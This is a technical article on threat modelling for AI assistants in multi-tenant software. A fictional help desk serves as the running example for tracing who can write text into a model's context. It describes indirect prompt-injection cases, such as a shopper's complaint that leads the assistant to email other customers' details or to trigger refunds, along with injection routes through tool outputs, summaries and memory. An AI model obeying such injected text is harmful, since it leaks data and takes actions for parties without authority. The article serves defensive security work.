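# Threat modelling for AI features in multi-tenant products: who can put text into a model's context

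## What a model's context is and why it matters who wrote it

A multi-tenant product is software that many customer organisations, called tenants, use from one shared system, each seeing only its own data. Help desks, payroll services and document stores often work this way. The company that builds and runs the product is the vendor. Many vendors now offer features built on a large language model, such as an assistant that answers an employee's questions about a support ticket. The vendor often uses a model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of training its own.

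A model's context is the text, sometimes with images or audio, that the application sends to the model with each call. In a business product, this material comes from the vendor's engineers, the tenant's staff, and people who work for neither. A writer is any person, organisation or program that can put text into a place the application later draws on. Writers matter because a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, so a sentence in a customer's complaint can change what the assistant does. Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could fail and how someone could attack it. For these features, it has to begin by identifying who can write to each place the application draws on.

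### A help desk with nine segments

Consider a fictional help-desk product that many companies share. One tenant is a furniture retailer. Its shoppers write in with complaints and questions, the product turns each message into a ticket, and the retailer's employees answer with the help of an assistant. The retailer has also linked its online shop to the help desk. Each time an employee asks a question, the application gathers nine segments, a segment being one identifiable piece of the context:

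1. the vendor's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that goes with every call
2. the customer administrator's instructions, in which the retailer sets its tone and refund policy
3. the employee's question
4. the ticket body and its attachments
5. ticket fields, such as the requester's display name
6. help articles
7. summaries of past tickets
8. order notes from the connected shop
9. saved memory, meaning notes that the assistant kept from earlier sessions

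The assistant also has tools, which are functions the model can call to read data or take an action. It can search the tenant's tickets, send email and issue refunds of up to $200.

An engineer could quickly see that the first three of the nine tell the assistant what to do and the other six are material for it to work on, but nothing in what reaches the model enforces that division.

### How the segments become one sequence

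Suppose an employee opens a ticket about a cracked table and asks whether the shopper is due a refund. The application's code loads the two sets of standing instructions and copies in the question. It reads the ticket and its fields from the database, searches for relevant help articles and past summaries, fetches the order notes from the shop, and adds the saved memory. Then it arranges all of this as a conversation.

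OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The system role is for OpenAI, the developer role for whoever builds the application, and the user role for the end user. The assistant role covers the model's own earlier output, and the tool role covers the output of programs. The surrounding software, not the model, assigns roles to the messages the model receives. Because the user role is also a catch-all for data, two competent engineers could put the same ticket body under different roles.

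Software next converts the messages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model receives them as one long sequence. In an example from an earlier version of the same document (OpenAI, 2024), a message from the assistant to a programming tool becomes a single string, in which special markers introduce the role, the recipient and the content in turn. The role label is therefore a few more tokens in the sequence. Providers train their models to give weight to it, and an application can stop people from typing the special markers. But an ordinary language model runs the same computation over every token, whatever role it arrived under.

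Engineers addressed a similar problem in databases with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately so that the database never parses a value as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. Microsoft's February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, describes conversation and instruction as parts of a single input stream, where a model can treat hostile text as an instruction. The same applies to images and audio when the model accepts them.

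The application usually calls the model more than once to answer a request. If the model's output is a request to search the tickets, the application runs the search, appends the result as a new tool message and calls the model again. As OpenAI describes it, this loop continues until the model produces a message that ends its turn. By the third call, the context can therefore include text that wasn't there when the employee pressed Enter. In the help desk, any shopper who ever wrote to the retailer may have written that text.

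### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attack techniques that introduces a taxonomy called PIAtlas, write the context as

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the set of data segments, such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and memory. The intended behaviour is to follow s and u and to treat d strictly as content. An attacker adds a text x. Putting x into u makes the injection direct, and putting it into one of the segments of d makes it indirect. The attack works if the model's response R achieves the attacker's objective O while breaking the rules in s or going against what the user wanted. Because models generate text by sampling, the same x can fail on one run and succeed on the next, so the attacker looks for the text with the best odds:

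sup over x of Pr[ JUDGE(R, O) = True ], with R drawn from LLM(T(C, x))

Here T(C, x) is the context with x placed in it, and JUDGE is a yes-or-no test of success. Damianakis and Psounis assume an attacker who knows roughly what kind of application is running but doesn't know the exact wording of the system prompt and can't see inside the model. Any shopper who has chatted with the retailer's support team would know that much.

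Direct prompt injection is text in the user's own message that makes the model override the application's instructions, as when an employee words a request so that the assistant ignores the refund policy. Indirect prompt injection uses instructions hidden in other content the model reads, such as an email, a document or a tool result. For example, a shopper might put instructions in the body of a complaint. When an employee asks for a summary of the ticket days later, the assistant follows the shopper's instructions and emails other shoppers' details to an address the shopper chose. The employee made an ordinary request and may never notice the leak.

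Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often call both "jailbreaks". A jailbreak targets the model's safety training to get content that the provider trained it to refuse, whereas an injection targets the instructions of an application or a user, and can't exist without such instructions to override. Getting a support assistant to recommend a competitor breaks no safety rule, yet Damianakis and Psounis count it as an injection. When a vendor is buying a model, its strong refusals of dangerous requests are therefore weak evidence that it will stop a shopper from redirecting a refund.

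The line between direct and indirect blurs when users paste text. In one *Model Spec* example, a user copies an article on productivity into a message and asks for an email summarising it. The last lines of the article ask the assistant to search the user's mail for identity numbers and forward them to a stranger. These lines arrive in the user's own message, but an outsider wrote them, and the user may not have read to the end. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary and ask about the odd request before acting on it. An inventory that recorded only "user message: employee" would miss the outsider.

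Security engineers have long called the underlying failure the confused deputy problem, in which a party misleads a program into using authority that the party lacks. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with the case of a compiler that had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission gave the billing file's name as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The help-desk assistant is in the same position. A shopper cannot issue refunds, but the assistant can issue them up to $200, and the shopper's words are in the model's context when it generates the assistant's next action. OpenAI describes much the same failure when it lists being misled by a third party, for instance through instructions on a website, as one way an assistant comes to pursue the wrong objective.

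A deputy is worth confusing because its permissions differ from the attacker's. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from one party's control to that of a party with different permissions. The retailer's contact form is a trust boundary, and so is the link between the shop and the help desk. A multi-tenant product also has one between every pair of tenants, even though their data may sit in the same tables on the same machines.

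### The authority that model providers assign to text

Because models read instructions from many parties, model providers have published rankings of whose instructions take priority. OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. From highest to lowest, the levels are root (fixed rules that nobody can override), system, developer, user and guideline (defaults that context alone can override). Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and any quoted or untrusted text have no authority.

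Anthropic takes a looser approach in its constitution for the Claude models. It names three principals whose instructions Claude should give weight to, which are Anthropic, operators (the companies that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them roughly in that order, but the hierarchy is not strict, since users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove. Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs", and Anthropic wants Claude to treat any instructions inside them as information, not as commands. Claude should still believe some inputs more than others, such as output from a well-established programming tool over a page from an unreliable website.

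Damianakis and Psounis condensed documents like these into a set of tiers. The first two columns below follow their summary, and the third shows where the nine help-desk segments fit.

| Tier | Channels | Help-desk segments |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The model trainer's hard rules and safety training | none |
| Full | The platform's or model provider's system prompt | none |
| High | The developer's or operator's prompt; tool definitions, except MCP descriptions | 1, and 2 if the application adds it to the developer prompt |
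| Medium | The end user's message; user-level customisation | 3, and 2 if the application passes it as customisation |
| Low or none | The model's own earlier turns and working notes (providers differ) | none at the start |
| None | Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, messages from sub-agents, MCP resources and tool descriptions, automatically extracted memory, uploaded files, text quoted in a user message | 4 to 9 |

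The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering tools and data to models through servers. Its specification also tells developers to distrust tool descriptions unless they come from a trusted server.

Damianakis and Psounis stress that the tiers are a summary, not a standard. More important for a vendor, the tiers describe how providers intend models to weigh text, which may differ from what the models do. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the specification, and researchers have measured models failing to keep instructions and data apart. A tier is therefore less reliable than a file permission, which stops a program from opening a file every time it tries. An attacker can try to make the model less likely to behave as intended, for example by formatting part of a ticket to resemble a system prompt.

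Even if a model followed the ranking perfectly, the vendor would still have work to do, because the ranking depends on a text's role and format, not on who wrote it. Under OpenAI's rules, an instruction in unquoted plain text takes the level of the message that contains it. Suppose the vendor's template inserts the requester's display name into the developer prompt so that drafted replies open with the right greeting. That one line of template code moves segment 5 from None, its level in the table above, to High, and whoever fills in the name field can now write instructions at that level. OpenAI provides a format for marking untrusted text inside a message, but the application has to use it.

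OpenAI also lets a higher-level instruction delegate authority to content that would otherwise have none. The company's own example shows the danger. A user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on an internal wiki page, and an attacker has changed the page. The help-desk equivalent would be a line in the system prompt telling the assistant to apply the refund steps in the help articles. That line is sensible, but it lets everyone who can edit a help article control refunds within the $200 limit.

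Neither provider's ranking has a place for the tenant. Both rankings fit a single company that builds an application and a user who talks to it. The retailer's administrator is in between, as a customer of the vendor who also sets rules for the retailer's employees. Anthropic writes that a party's role in the conversation, not the kind of entity it is, decides whether it counts as operator or user, which leaves the choice with the vendor. If the vendor puts segment 2 in the developer prompt, the administrator gets the same standing as the vendor's own engineers and can perhaps contradict them.

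### Threat modelling, and what a map of writers adds

Threat modelling for software is more than twenty-five years old, and much of it now follows a scheme of four questions from the security consultant Adam Shostack, set out in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024). "What are we working on?" calls for a description of the system. Shostack prefers this wording to "what are we building?" because it keeps attention on the part that is changing now, which is still easy to fix. For the help desk, that part is the assistant and whatever feeds it. "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain, so that people with no security background can answer. "What are we going to do about it?" allows for more than technical fixes, since a team may mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer a risk, or drop the feature. "Did we do a good job?" covers both whether the team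 found and handled real problems and whether the effort was worth repeating.

Teams commonly answer the opening question with a data flow diagram, which shows external entities (people or systems outside the team's control), processes, data stores, and the flows between them. Engineers add trust boundaries as lines that some flows cross. Shostack points out that these diagrams predate threat modelling and that teams can manage without them. To identify what can go wrong, many teams go through STRIDE, a checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

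Security practitioners applied this practice to language-model features early. In 2023 AI Village, a community of security researchers and data scientists, published a threat model of a generic language-model application. They drew the application as a data flow diagram, marked its trust boundaries and applied STRIDE to them. The diagram showed text inputs as flows that cross a trust boundary.

Microsoft's 2026 guidance calls the prompt assembly pipeline, the code that builds the context, "a first-class security boundary". It warns that trust assumptions accumulate there unnoticed as software retrieves, transforms, stores and reuses text. Microsoft tells teams to start by mapping where untrusted data enters the system, to treat every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default, and to rank the risks by impact.

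Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, offers a counterpart to STRIDE for teams that call a language model but do not train one. The letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. A team asks how each of the eight could happen at each model component in its diagram. It can still use ordinary data flow diagrams, and STRIDE still covers the rest of the system. Shostack intends the eight as prompts for thought and warns that a real threat may not fit neatly under one of them. He leaves out controls on purpose because they change faster than the threats. He considers prompt injection, the first of the eight, currently unsolvable. In his example, a claimant's note in an expense system causes the model to approve a hotel bill outside policy. He adds that the effects of an injection are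 limited only by what the model can do.

A vendor would do well to use this guidance, but Microsoft's "untrusted data" and Shostack's question of how "someone" could inject a prompt leave unspecified who distrusts the data and who that someone is. Those details are easy to get wrong when many tenants share a product. The retailer's administrator has every right to instruct the assistant in the retailer's own sessions, but the same paragraph in another tenant's session would be a stranger's text. A record of who can write to segment 2 and whose session reads it can express this difference, which a single label of trusted or untrusted cannot.

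A data flow diagram can obscure who wrote the text in a prompt. In an ordinary diagram of the help desk, an arrow runs from the ticket database to the process that assembles the prompt. Because the vendor owns both ends, the arrow crosses no boundary and looks safe, even though the ticket's text came in earlier through the contact form, from someone the retailer has never met. The diagram can show that earlier crossing if someone traces the text back to it, but the notation doesn't require this. A map of writers has a row for each segment of the context, and the row must name everyone who can put text there, no matter how long before the prompt is assembled or how many systems the text passes through.

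Working from writers and routes is also more practical than working from lists of attack phrases. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens. They argue that successful attacks cluster around a limited number of techniques, which helps people who test models, but the attacker still chooses the words. A team can instead review the channels, the routes by which text travels into the context, because the vendor chooses those. The help desk starts each session with nine segments, which a team can review in an afternoon.

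## Listing every piece of text that enters the context

An engineer could write the list of nine help-desk segments from memory, but a list written from memory will leave things out. Microsoft warns that threat modelling works only when a team examines the system as it really operates, not the simplified version in design documents. For a model feature, the team can start from the text the model received and work backwards in four steps:

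1. Find every place where the code calls a model.
2. Record the complete context of each call.
3. Split the recorded context into segments.
4. Trace each segment back through code, database queries and tools to the field where someone wrote its text.

Listing the text that each product feature uses can miss text that enters the context by accident. For example, the help desk's feature list would include "looks up orders", which an engineer would take to mean prices and delivery dates. But the connection to the shop returns the whole order record, including any note the shopper left for the courier. Nobody would think to list that note, because no feature was designed around it. An engineer who reads the recorded context will find the note and have to explain how it got there.

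### Recording the complete context

Three parts of the help desk call a model: the assistant, a background job that summarises each ticket when an employee closes it, and another that picks out notes to save to memory when a session ends. Users never see the two background calls, but their output later enters the assistant's context as segments 7 and 9. Each of the three calls needs its own inventory.

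To find the calls, an engineer can search the code for functions from the model provider's client library. CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws in source code, includes a list of functions that pass text to a model. The additions announced in GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) cover OpenAI's video prompts and voice-session instructions, Anthropic's older completion prompts, and Google's cached content and system instructions, all of which a search for chat messages alone could miss.

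Ordinary logging may not capture the text of a model call. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, defines separate fields for the system instructions, the messages in the order sent, and the tool definitions in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. All three fields are opt-in, partly because they can contain personal data and partly because tool definitions can be long. A log with default settings could therefore include the model's name and the number of tokens but none of the text. Logging software may also truncate the messages and system instructions. For the inventory, the team should record all three fields without truncation, in a test tenant filled with made-up data.

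A complete log of the request may not contain the complete context. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, when an application gives Claude tools, Anthropic's servers build a system prompt that combines the tool definitions and settings with the application's own prompt and some formatting instructions. Some services also store the conversation history on their own servers, so a request may contain only the newest message. The team should add a row for whatever text the provider adds, even if the team can't see the exact wording.

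One recording isn't enough either, because empty fields don't appear in it. The test ticket should have a recognisable value in every field, an attachment and a linked order. The tester should also make a tool fail so that its error message appears, and should record every call the assistant makes while answering. Someone still has to read the code that assembles the prompt and look for branches the test didn't reach.

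Splitting the record is mostly mechanical, because a new piece begins wherever the origin of the text changes. For example, "Customer: Dana Lee" has two pieces, a label from the vendor's template and a name from the ticket. A single tool result may have thirty fields with different origins. Every character in the record should end up in a row of the inventory, and any text left over came through a channel nobody has listed yet.

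### Tracing text to its source

Suppose the recorded context contains the words "leave with the neighbour at number 12". In the code, the prompt template takes them from the order record, which comes from the shop's connector, the integration that lets the help desk read from the shop. The shop's documentation shows that this field holds whatever the shopper types into a box at checkout. The trace can end at that box because a person wrote the words there. If it had ended at the connector, the inventory would list the source only as "the shop", which could mean the shopper, the retailer's staff or the shop's own software.

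*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the source that an attacker controls from the medium through which a tool reads it. For example, an attacker can publish a web page without compromising the search engine that indexes it, and the search engine then delivers the attacker's text while working as intended. Similarly, the shop's connector can be encrypted, authenticated and free of bugs and still deliver whatever the shopper typed at checkout. The inventory needs separate columns for source and medium because a security review of one reveals little about the other. Copying text doesn't change its source, and the paper still counts text as attacker-controlled after software has stored it locally, for instance in a cached response or an installed package.

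A database column is usually a medium too, so the trace doesn't end there. The engineer has to find every piece of code that writes to the column. The body of a help-desk ticket may come from the contact form, an incoming email, the vendor's public API, or a file that the retailer imported when it switched from another help desk. Text can also come from the vendor's other products. The prompt injection entry in MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses mentions adjacent products as a source of data. If the vendor also sells a live-chat tool that shares the same customer table, a shopper may have entered a display name through that tool.

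Code analysis can help build this inventory. CodeQL has a query for JavaScript and TypeScript that follows user-controlled values into system prompts. The query's documentation, GitHub's *System prompt injection*, also shows code that copies a value from a web request into a tool's description. Tool definitions therefore belong in the inventory, even though the vendor's engineers appear to have written them.

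With its default settings, though, such an analysis can miss stored text. According to GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for JavaScript*, CodeQL by default treats only data from the network as unsafe, and database reads are an optional category. For example, a shopper's display name enters the help desk in one web request, and the assistant's code reads it from the database in another, perhaps weeks later. The default analysis may report nothing about the second request. If the team turns on database reads, CodeQL can report the path from the database to the prompt, but an engineer still has to work out how the text got into the database.

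The hardest segments to trace are those that an earlier model call produced, such as the summaries of past tickets. No person writes to the summary table, so it isn't their source. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a paper on tracking information through AI agents, points out that simple word matching fails because models routinely summarise and translate what they read. Text can also influence an output without leaving any words in it. For example, if the memory job saves a standard note whenever a shopper mentions legal action, the shopper controls whether the note exists, even though it contains none of their words.

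The safe rule is to treat every input of the earlier call as a source of its output. *Sightline* (2026), which studies how program analysis should handle model calls, notes that this rule never misses a flow but also labels outputs with inputs that had no effect on them. Over-labelling is a serious nuisance in software that blocks actions based on labels, but in an inventory it only adds a few rows that someone may not have needed to read.

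Software can narrow the list. *LMLineage* (2026) describes a system that runs alongside an agent and records its conversation turns, retrieved documents, tool results and memory writes. For each sentence of output, it finds the best-matching passage in each input document, compares those passages and assigns a confidence between 0 and 1. This could help an engineer explain one suspicious summary. But a low score is a poor reason to delete a row from the list, because any method that drops inputs will sometimes drop one that belongs there. *Sightline* argues that nobody can rely on such a method unless its miss rate is stated.

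### Why the unit is a field

Giving each connected service one row, marked trusted or untrusted, is too coarse because a single service can supply both kinds of text. Developers who automate their work on GitHub ran into this problem before language models were common. GitHub Actions runs scripts when something happens in a code repository, and each script receives a bundle of data about the event. Lobacevski (2021), in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, pointed out that the bundle mixes text an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, with values an outsider is unlikely to control, such as the number of a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Branch names and email addresses were the less obvious dangers, because their formats allow more than most developers realise.

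GitHub's *Script injections* identifies untrusted data by the endings of field names, including title, body, label, message, email and ref. GitHub itself sends these fields over the same connection as the safe ones. The attacks it describes put commands into scripts, but the same way of listing untrusted fields works for prompts.

Even an operation that the user starts and is entitled to perform can return fields that other people control. For example, when an employee asks an assistant to merge a pull request, the employee controls the merge, but the result may include the pull request's title, which someone else wrote. Similarly, looking up a colleague's profile returns a biography that the colleague can change at any time.

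Zhang and colleagues describe a more surprising case in a tool that updates user group settings in the workplace chat service Slack. An attacker with permission to edit a group puts instructions in its description. When another user later asks an assistant to rename the group, the tool may return the old description along with the new name. An engineer could easily leave this tool out of an inventory, thinking it only writes data. The researchers identified the route from the tool's published description and found support for it in the source code. They couldn't test it on a live system because that required a paid workspace and permission to manage groups.

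### Tools whose code the vendor cannot read

A vendor can trace text through its own code, but other companies run many of the connectors that its customers want. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 (16%) of the 18,770 servers in the official registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) were available over the network but had no published package or source code. Their prototype, MCPSEC, audits such servers using only each tool's published name, description and input format.

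MCPSEC works in two stages. In the first, a language model guesses how each tool works inside, including which outside services it reads, whether an attacker could have written any of that data, and what the tool returns. MCPSEC prompts the model to include guesses based on weak evidence so that it misses fewer routes. Ordinary code then joins the guesses into paths and checks that each one runs from an attacker-controlled source to the tool's output. In the second stage, the model rates each path on four axes and briefly describes how an attack along it might work. MCPSEC flags the tool if at least one path looks exploitable.

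| Axis | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload fidelity | The source text arrives intact | – | The tool summarises or reduces the text |
| Attacker control | Anyone can write the text, or it arrives with third-party software | The writer needs an account or role on the platform | The writer needs local access |
| Expressiveness | Free text | – | Hashes, identifiers or fixed choices |
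| Sanitisation | No explicit defence | Truncation or length limits | Effective escaping, filtering or redaction |

The shopper's delivery note is high-risk on all four axes if the shop allows purchases without an account. The order number in the same record comes through the same connector but scores low on expressiveness because it can't contain an instruction.

To test MCPSEC, Zhang and colleagues drew 20 servers at random from 86 popular ones and took up to ten tools from each, 177 in all. The servers covered web search, browser control, workplace collaboration and cloud infrastructure. All were open source so that the researchers could check the predictions against the code, but MCPSEC was not given the code.

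The researchers then tested which tools were vulnerable. They planted a harmless token in a field they controlled, such as the body of an issue or the description of a label, and called the tool to see whether the token came back. If it did, they replaced it with real injection text inside their own copy of the server, so that they never stored attack text on a live service. They confirmed that 95 tools were vulnerable. A vendor can use the harmless token on its own to check whether a field reaches the model.

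A tool counts as vulnerable here if an attacker can control a source, the tool retrieves that source in realistic use, and the text reaches the tool's output in a form that can still express instructions. A model doesn't have to obey the text, because that depends on the model and the attacker's wording. The 95 tools therefore give attackers a way to get instructions into a model's context, but the study doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

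MCPSEC found 94 of the 95 (98.9%), at an average cost of $1.65 per server. The baseline found 81 (85.3%). It used the same underlying model, GPT-5.4, with the same descriptions and the same four axes, and could revise its answer, but it didn't have to reconstruct the data flows first. Of its 14 misses, 12 were in workplace collaboration, the category that includes GitHub, Slack and Google Workspace. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the baseline assessing each tool as a whole. It classified merging a pull request or retrieving a profile as a trusted interaction with the platform, whereas MCPSEC examined each returned field. A help desk resembles this category more than the other three, since most of its data is text that people wrote through accounts and forms.

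The 98.9% is less impressive than it sounds because MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools, and flagging every tool would have found all 95. With two other models, MCPSEC did find all 95, but it flagged 154 and 164 tools. The baseline flagged only 98 tools, and the researchers confirmed 83% of those flags, compared with 66% of MCPSEC's. MCPSEC therefore found 13 more of the 95 tools than the baseline did, but flagged 45 more tools to do so. The extra flags are worth checking when building an inventory, since an unnecessary row takes minutes to check and a missing row may stay missing for years.

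The share of false alarms is unknown, because the 82 unconfirmed tools aren't known to be safe. Some return no outside text. Others needed a paid subscription, or the researchers could have tested them only by doing something irreversible or visible to strangers. The researchers couldn't prove that the rest were safe.

The researchers also read the source code of the 143 flagged tools and found that 132 (92.3%) passed on outside text with no sanitisation, while five had partial filtering and six had effective defences. MCPSEC had already flagged these tools, so the percentage could differ for tools in general. Still, Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers of these servers treat any valid response from a service as safe to give to a model. This sets the trust boundary by how text arrives, regardless of where it originated.

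Deliberate defences were rarely the reason a predicted attack turned out to be unrealistic. The code fully or partly contradicted 38 of the predictions. In 24 of these cases the tool reduced the outside text to something like an identifier or a count, and in 22, some of them the same cases, it summarised or reformatted the text too heavily for the attack to work. Sanitisation played a part in only six. Most of the protection was a side effect of how the tool worked, and a routine update could remove it. A vendor should record how each tool processes the text today but shouldn't count that processing as a security control.

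Published descriptions are also a weak guide to what a tool returns. Human evaluators who saw only the descriptions agreed with MCPSEC's expressiveness ratings 86.7% of the time, but agreement fell to 62.9% after they read the code. The evaluators were among the study's authors, though they assigned these ratings without seeing MCPSEC's. Someone should therefore call each tool and read the output before a vendor adds a connector, even if the description seems clear.

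Finally, MCPSEC considers one tool and one path at a time. It doesn't cover multi-step attacks, how an application builds its prompt, memory that accumulates over a conversation, or combinations of servers. In the help desk, a shopper's words can go through the summarising job into a table and reach the assistant weeks later. Tracing back from the assistant's context reveals this route, but reading the tool descriptions would not.

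### The help-desk inventory

The table below shows the result of applying the four steps to the assistant's calls. Transformation and format correspond to MCPSEC's axes of fidelity and expressiveness. The table doesn't yet show who may write to each field, which requires separate work on the product's permissions.

| Segment | Source field | Medium | Transformation | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
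| 1. System prompt | Template file in the vendor's code | Application code | None | Free text |
| 2. Administrator's instructions | Instructions box on the settings page | Settings table | None | Free text |
| 3. Employee's question | Chat box | Web request | None | Free text |
| 3. Text pasted into the question | Unknown | Web request | None | Free text |
| 4. Ticket body | Contact form, email body, public interface or import file | Ticket database | Code removes formatting | Free text |
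| 4. Attachment | File the requester sent | File store | Software extracts text from documents; images go through unchanged | Free text or image |
| 4. Attachment's file name | Name of the file on the requester's device | Ticket database | None | Short free text |
| 5. Display name | Name box on the form, or sender's name in an email | Ticket database | None | Short free text |
| 5. Ticket status | Status menu or public interface | Ticket database | None | Fixed choices |
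| 6. Help articles | Title and body in the article editor | Search index | Search selects the best-matching passages | Free text |
| 7. Past summaries | Messages, replies and staff notes on closed tickets | Summarising job, then summary table | A model summarises | Free text |
| 8. Order notes | Note box at the shop's checkout; staff note box in the shop | Shop connector | None | Free text |
| 8. Order number | Generated by the shop | Shop connector | None | Identifier |
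| 9. Saved memory | Any field that reached an earlier session | Memory job, then memory table | A model selects and rewrites | Free text |
| 10. Tool definitions | Vendor's code; refund reasons on the settings page | Application code and settings table, then the provider's software | The provider adds its own text | Free text |
| 11. Ticket-search results | Subject, body and display name of any matching ticket | Search tool | Code shortens long tickets | Free text |
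| 12. Refund result | Note box at the shop's checkout; the shop's payment records | Refund tool | None | Free text and numbers |

The last three segments weren't in the original list of nine. The tool definitions seemed to be the vendor's text until someone traced the list of refund reasons, which the application copies from the retailer's settings page into the refund tool's description. Search results were missing because the assistant fetches them only after the session starts.

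The refund result resembles the Slack case. The shop returns the updated order record, including the delivery note, where an engineer would expect a short confirmation. A shopper can therefore use the note to put text in front of the model immediately after it issues a refund, even if the vendor has removed order notes from the starting context. Anyone who later blocks or filters a source needs to find every row where it appears.

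Rows for pasted text and fixed-format fields are easy to get wrong. The source of pasted text should be listed as "unknown", not "employee", because the application receives it in the same string as the employee's question and can't trace where it came from. Fixed formats need checking in the code. The status menu offers five choices on screen, but if the public interface accepts any string for that field, ticket status should be listed as free text.

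## Working out who can write to each source

The inventory traces each piece of text to a field, but several kinds of people may be able to write to it. Nine classes of writer cover most business products. The table below shows which help-desk segments each class can write to directly, before any copying.

| Class | In the help desk | Direct access |
|---|---|---|
| User in the session | The employee who is asking the assistant a question | 3 |
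| Colleagues | The retailer's other employees | 5 (status), 6, 8 (staff note), staff notes that feed 7 |
| Guests | A delivery company that the retailer has invited to open tickets about damaged goods | 4, 5 |
| Customer's administrators | The people who manage the retailer's settings | 2, refund reasons in 10 |
| Other tenants | Other companies that use the help desk | None by design |
| Anonymous outsiders | Shoppers, and anyone else who finds the contact form | 4, 5 (display name), 8 (checkout note) |
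| Connected suppliers | The company that runs the shop software | 8, 12 |
| Vendor's staff | Engineers and support staff | 1, 10 |
| Model provider | The company that runs the model | The text it adds around 10 |

Guests need their own class because they have accounts inside the tenant but work for someone else. Some products already treat them differently. For example, Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack channels, now in public beta, can drop to channel-only access when a guest is present.

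Other tenants have no direct access because the help desk is supposed to keep its customers apart. Some products deliberately let one tenant supply text to another's assistant, which adds a class of writer. Slackbot, the assistant built into Slack, accepts "skills", which are step-by-step instructions for a task. By default, Slack lets members share skills with other organisations, and a separate setting controls whether members can add skills from outside.

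### Why read permissions and sign-in are not enough

Most products already control what each person can read, but those permissions don't determine who can write to each source. Slack tells customers that its AI features use only data the member could already open, and that an AI search never returns anything an ordinary search would not. That keeps other people's private messages private, but it doesn't establish who wrote the text that the member can open. For example, anyone in the world can write to an email inbox that only one person can read.

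Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) propose *Conflux*, a defence that restricts what an agent can do and records authorship and read access as separate relations between people and documents. They also prove that no check on the text alone can replace a record of its author. For example, a model could receive identical text and an identical request in two runs, where the document's author is allowed to cause the requested action in the first but is an attacker in the second. A deterministic check that uses only the text must return the same result both times, so it either allows the attacker's action or blocks the legitimate one.

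The proof concerns guarantees against a model that behaves as badly as possible, so a filter that reads text may still stop many attacks in practice. It will have trouble catching text that is worded normally and is a problem only because of who wrote it. For example, a request to issue a full refund is routine from a manager, but a shopper isn't entitled to make that decision.

If the retailer authenticates shoppers by making them verify an email address before they open a ticket, it will know whom to block after an attack, but a verified shopper can still type anything. The attackers in both the Slack and ServiceNow demonstrations described below had valid accounts.

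The name on record can also be false, so a list of permitted writers is correct only if the sign-in system works. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* describes a flaw that let attackers impersonate users in ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for internal help desks. An attacker could run a built-in AI agent as an administrator to create a new account and give it full access, without logging in as a real user.

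### Calculating the writers of every source

Let W(s) be the set of writers to source s. At the start it contains everyone who can write to s directly. Then, for every source r that software or a model copies into s, add the writers of r:

W(s) ← W(s) ∪ W(r)

This step repeats for every source until a full pass changes nothing. The sets of writers only grow and the number of writers is finite, so the process always ends. A summary, a translation or a saved note counts as a copy of everything the model read to produce it.

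Before starting, an engineer has to find where the product copies text from one source to another. In the help desk, a search for code that writes to the articles table finds a job that automatically publishes ticket summaries as help articles. The table below tracks which of the original nine segments outsiders can write to. Each pass uses the sets from the end of the previous one.

| Segment | Direct writers | Copied in from | Outsiders first appear |
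|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System prompt | Vendor's staff | – | Never |
| 2. Administrator's instructions | Administrators | – | Never |
| 3. Employee's question, as typed | The employee | – | Never |
| 4. Ticket body and attachments | Outsiders, guests | – | At the start |
| 5. Ticket fields | Outsiders, guests, employees | – | At the start |
| 6. Help articles | Employees | 7 | Second pass |
| 7. Past summaries | Employees, through staff notes | 4, and replies that the assistant drafted | First pass |
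| 8. Order notes | Outsiders, employees, the shop's supplier | – | At the start |
| 9. Saved memory | Nobody | Every segment of earlier sessions | First pass |

Outsiders write directly to three of the nine segments. The first pass adds past summaries and saved memory, because background jobs build both from tickets. The second pass adds help articles, because the help desk publishes summaries as articles and the first pass showed that outsiders can influence summaries. The third pass adds none for outsiders, so they reach six segments in total.

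An engineer who stopped after one pass would have recorded help articles as the employees' own work, missing that they can contain text from shoppers' complaints. If the system prompt tells the model to follow those articles when handling refunds, the model could treat a sentence from a complaint as a refund rule.

The inventory added three segments: tool definitions, ticket-search results and refund results. Only the last two carry shoppers' text, which brings the total to eight of the twelve segments.

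These counts leave out pasted text, whose source the inventory lists as unknown. In *Conflux*, a single input with no recorded author makes the whole context unknown. The help-desk team can be equally cautious by assuming that anyone could have written the pasted text.

Repeating the calculation also handles loops. For example, employees send replies that the assistant drafted, the summarising job reads those replies, and the assistant later reads the summaries. Following each chain around such a loop would never finish, but the sets of writers stop growing after a few passes.

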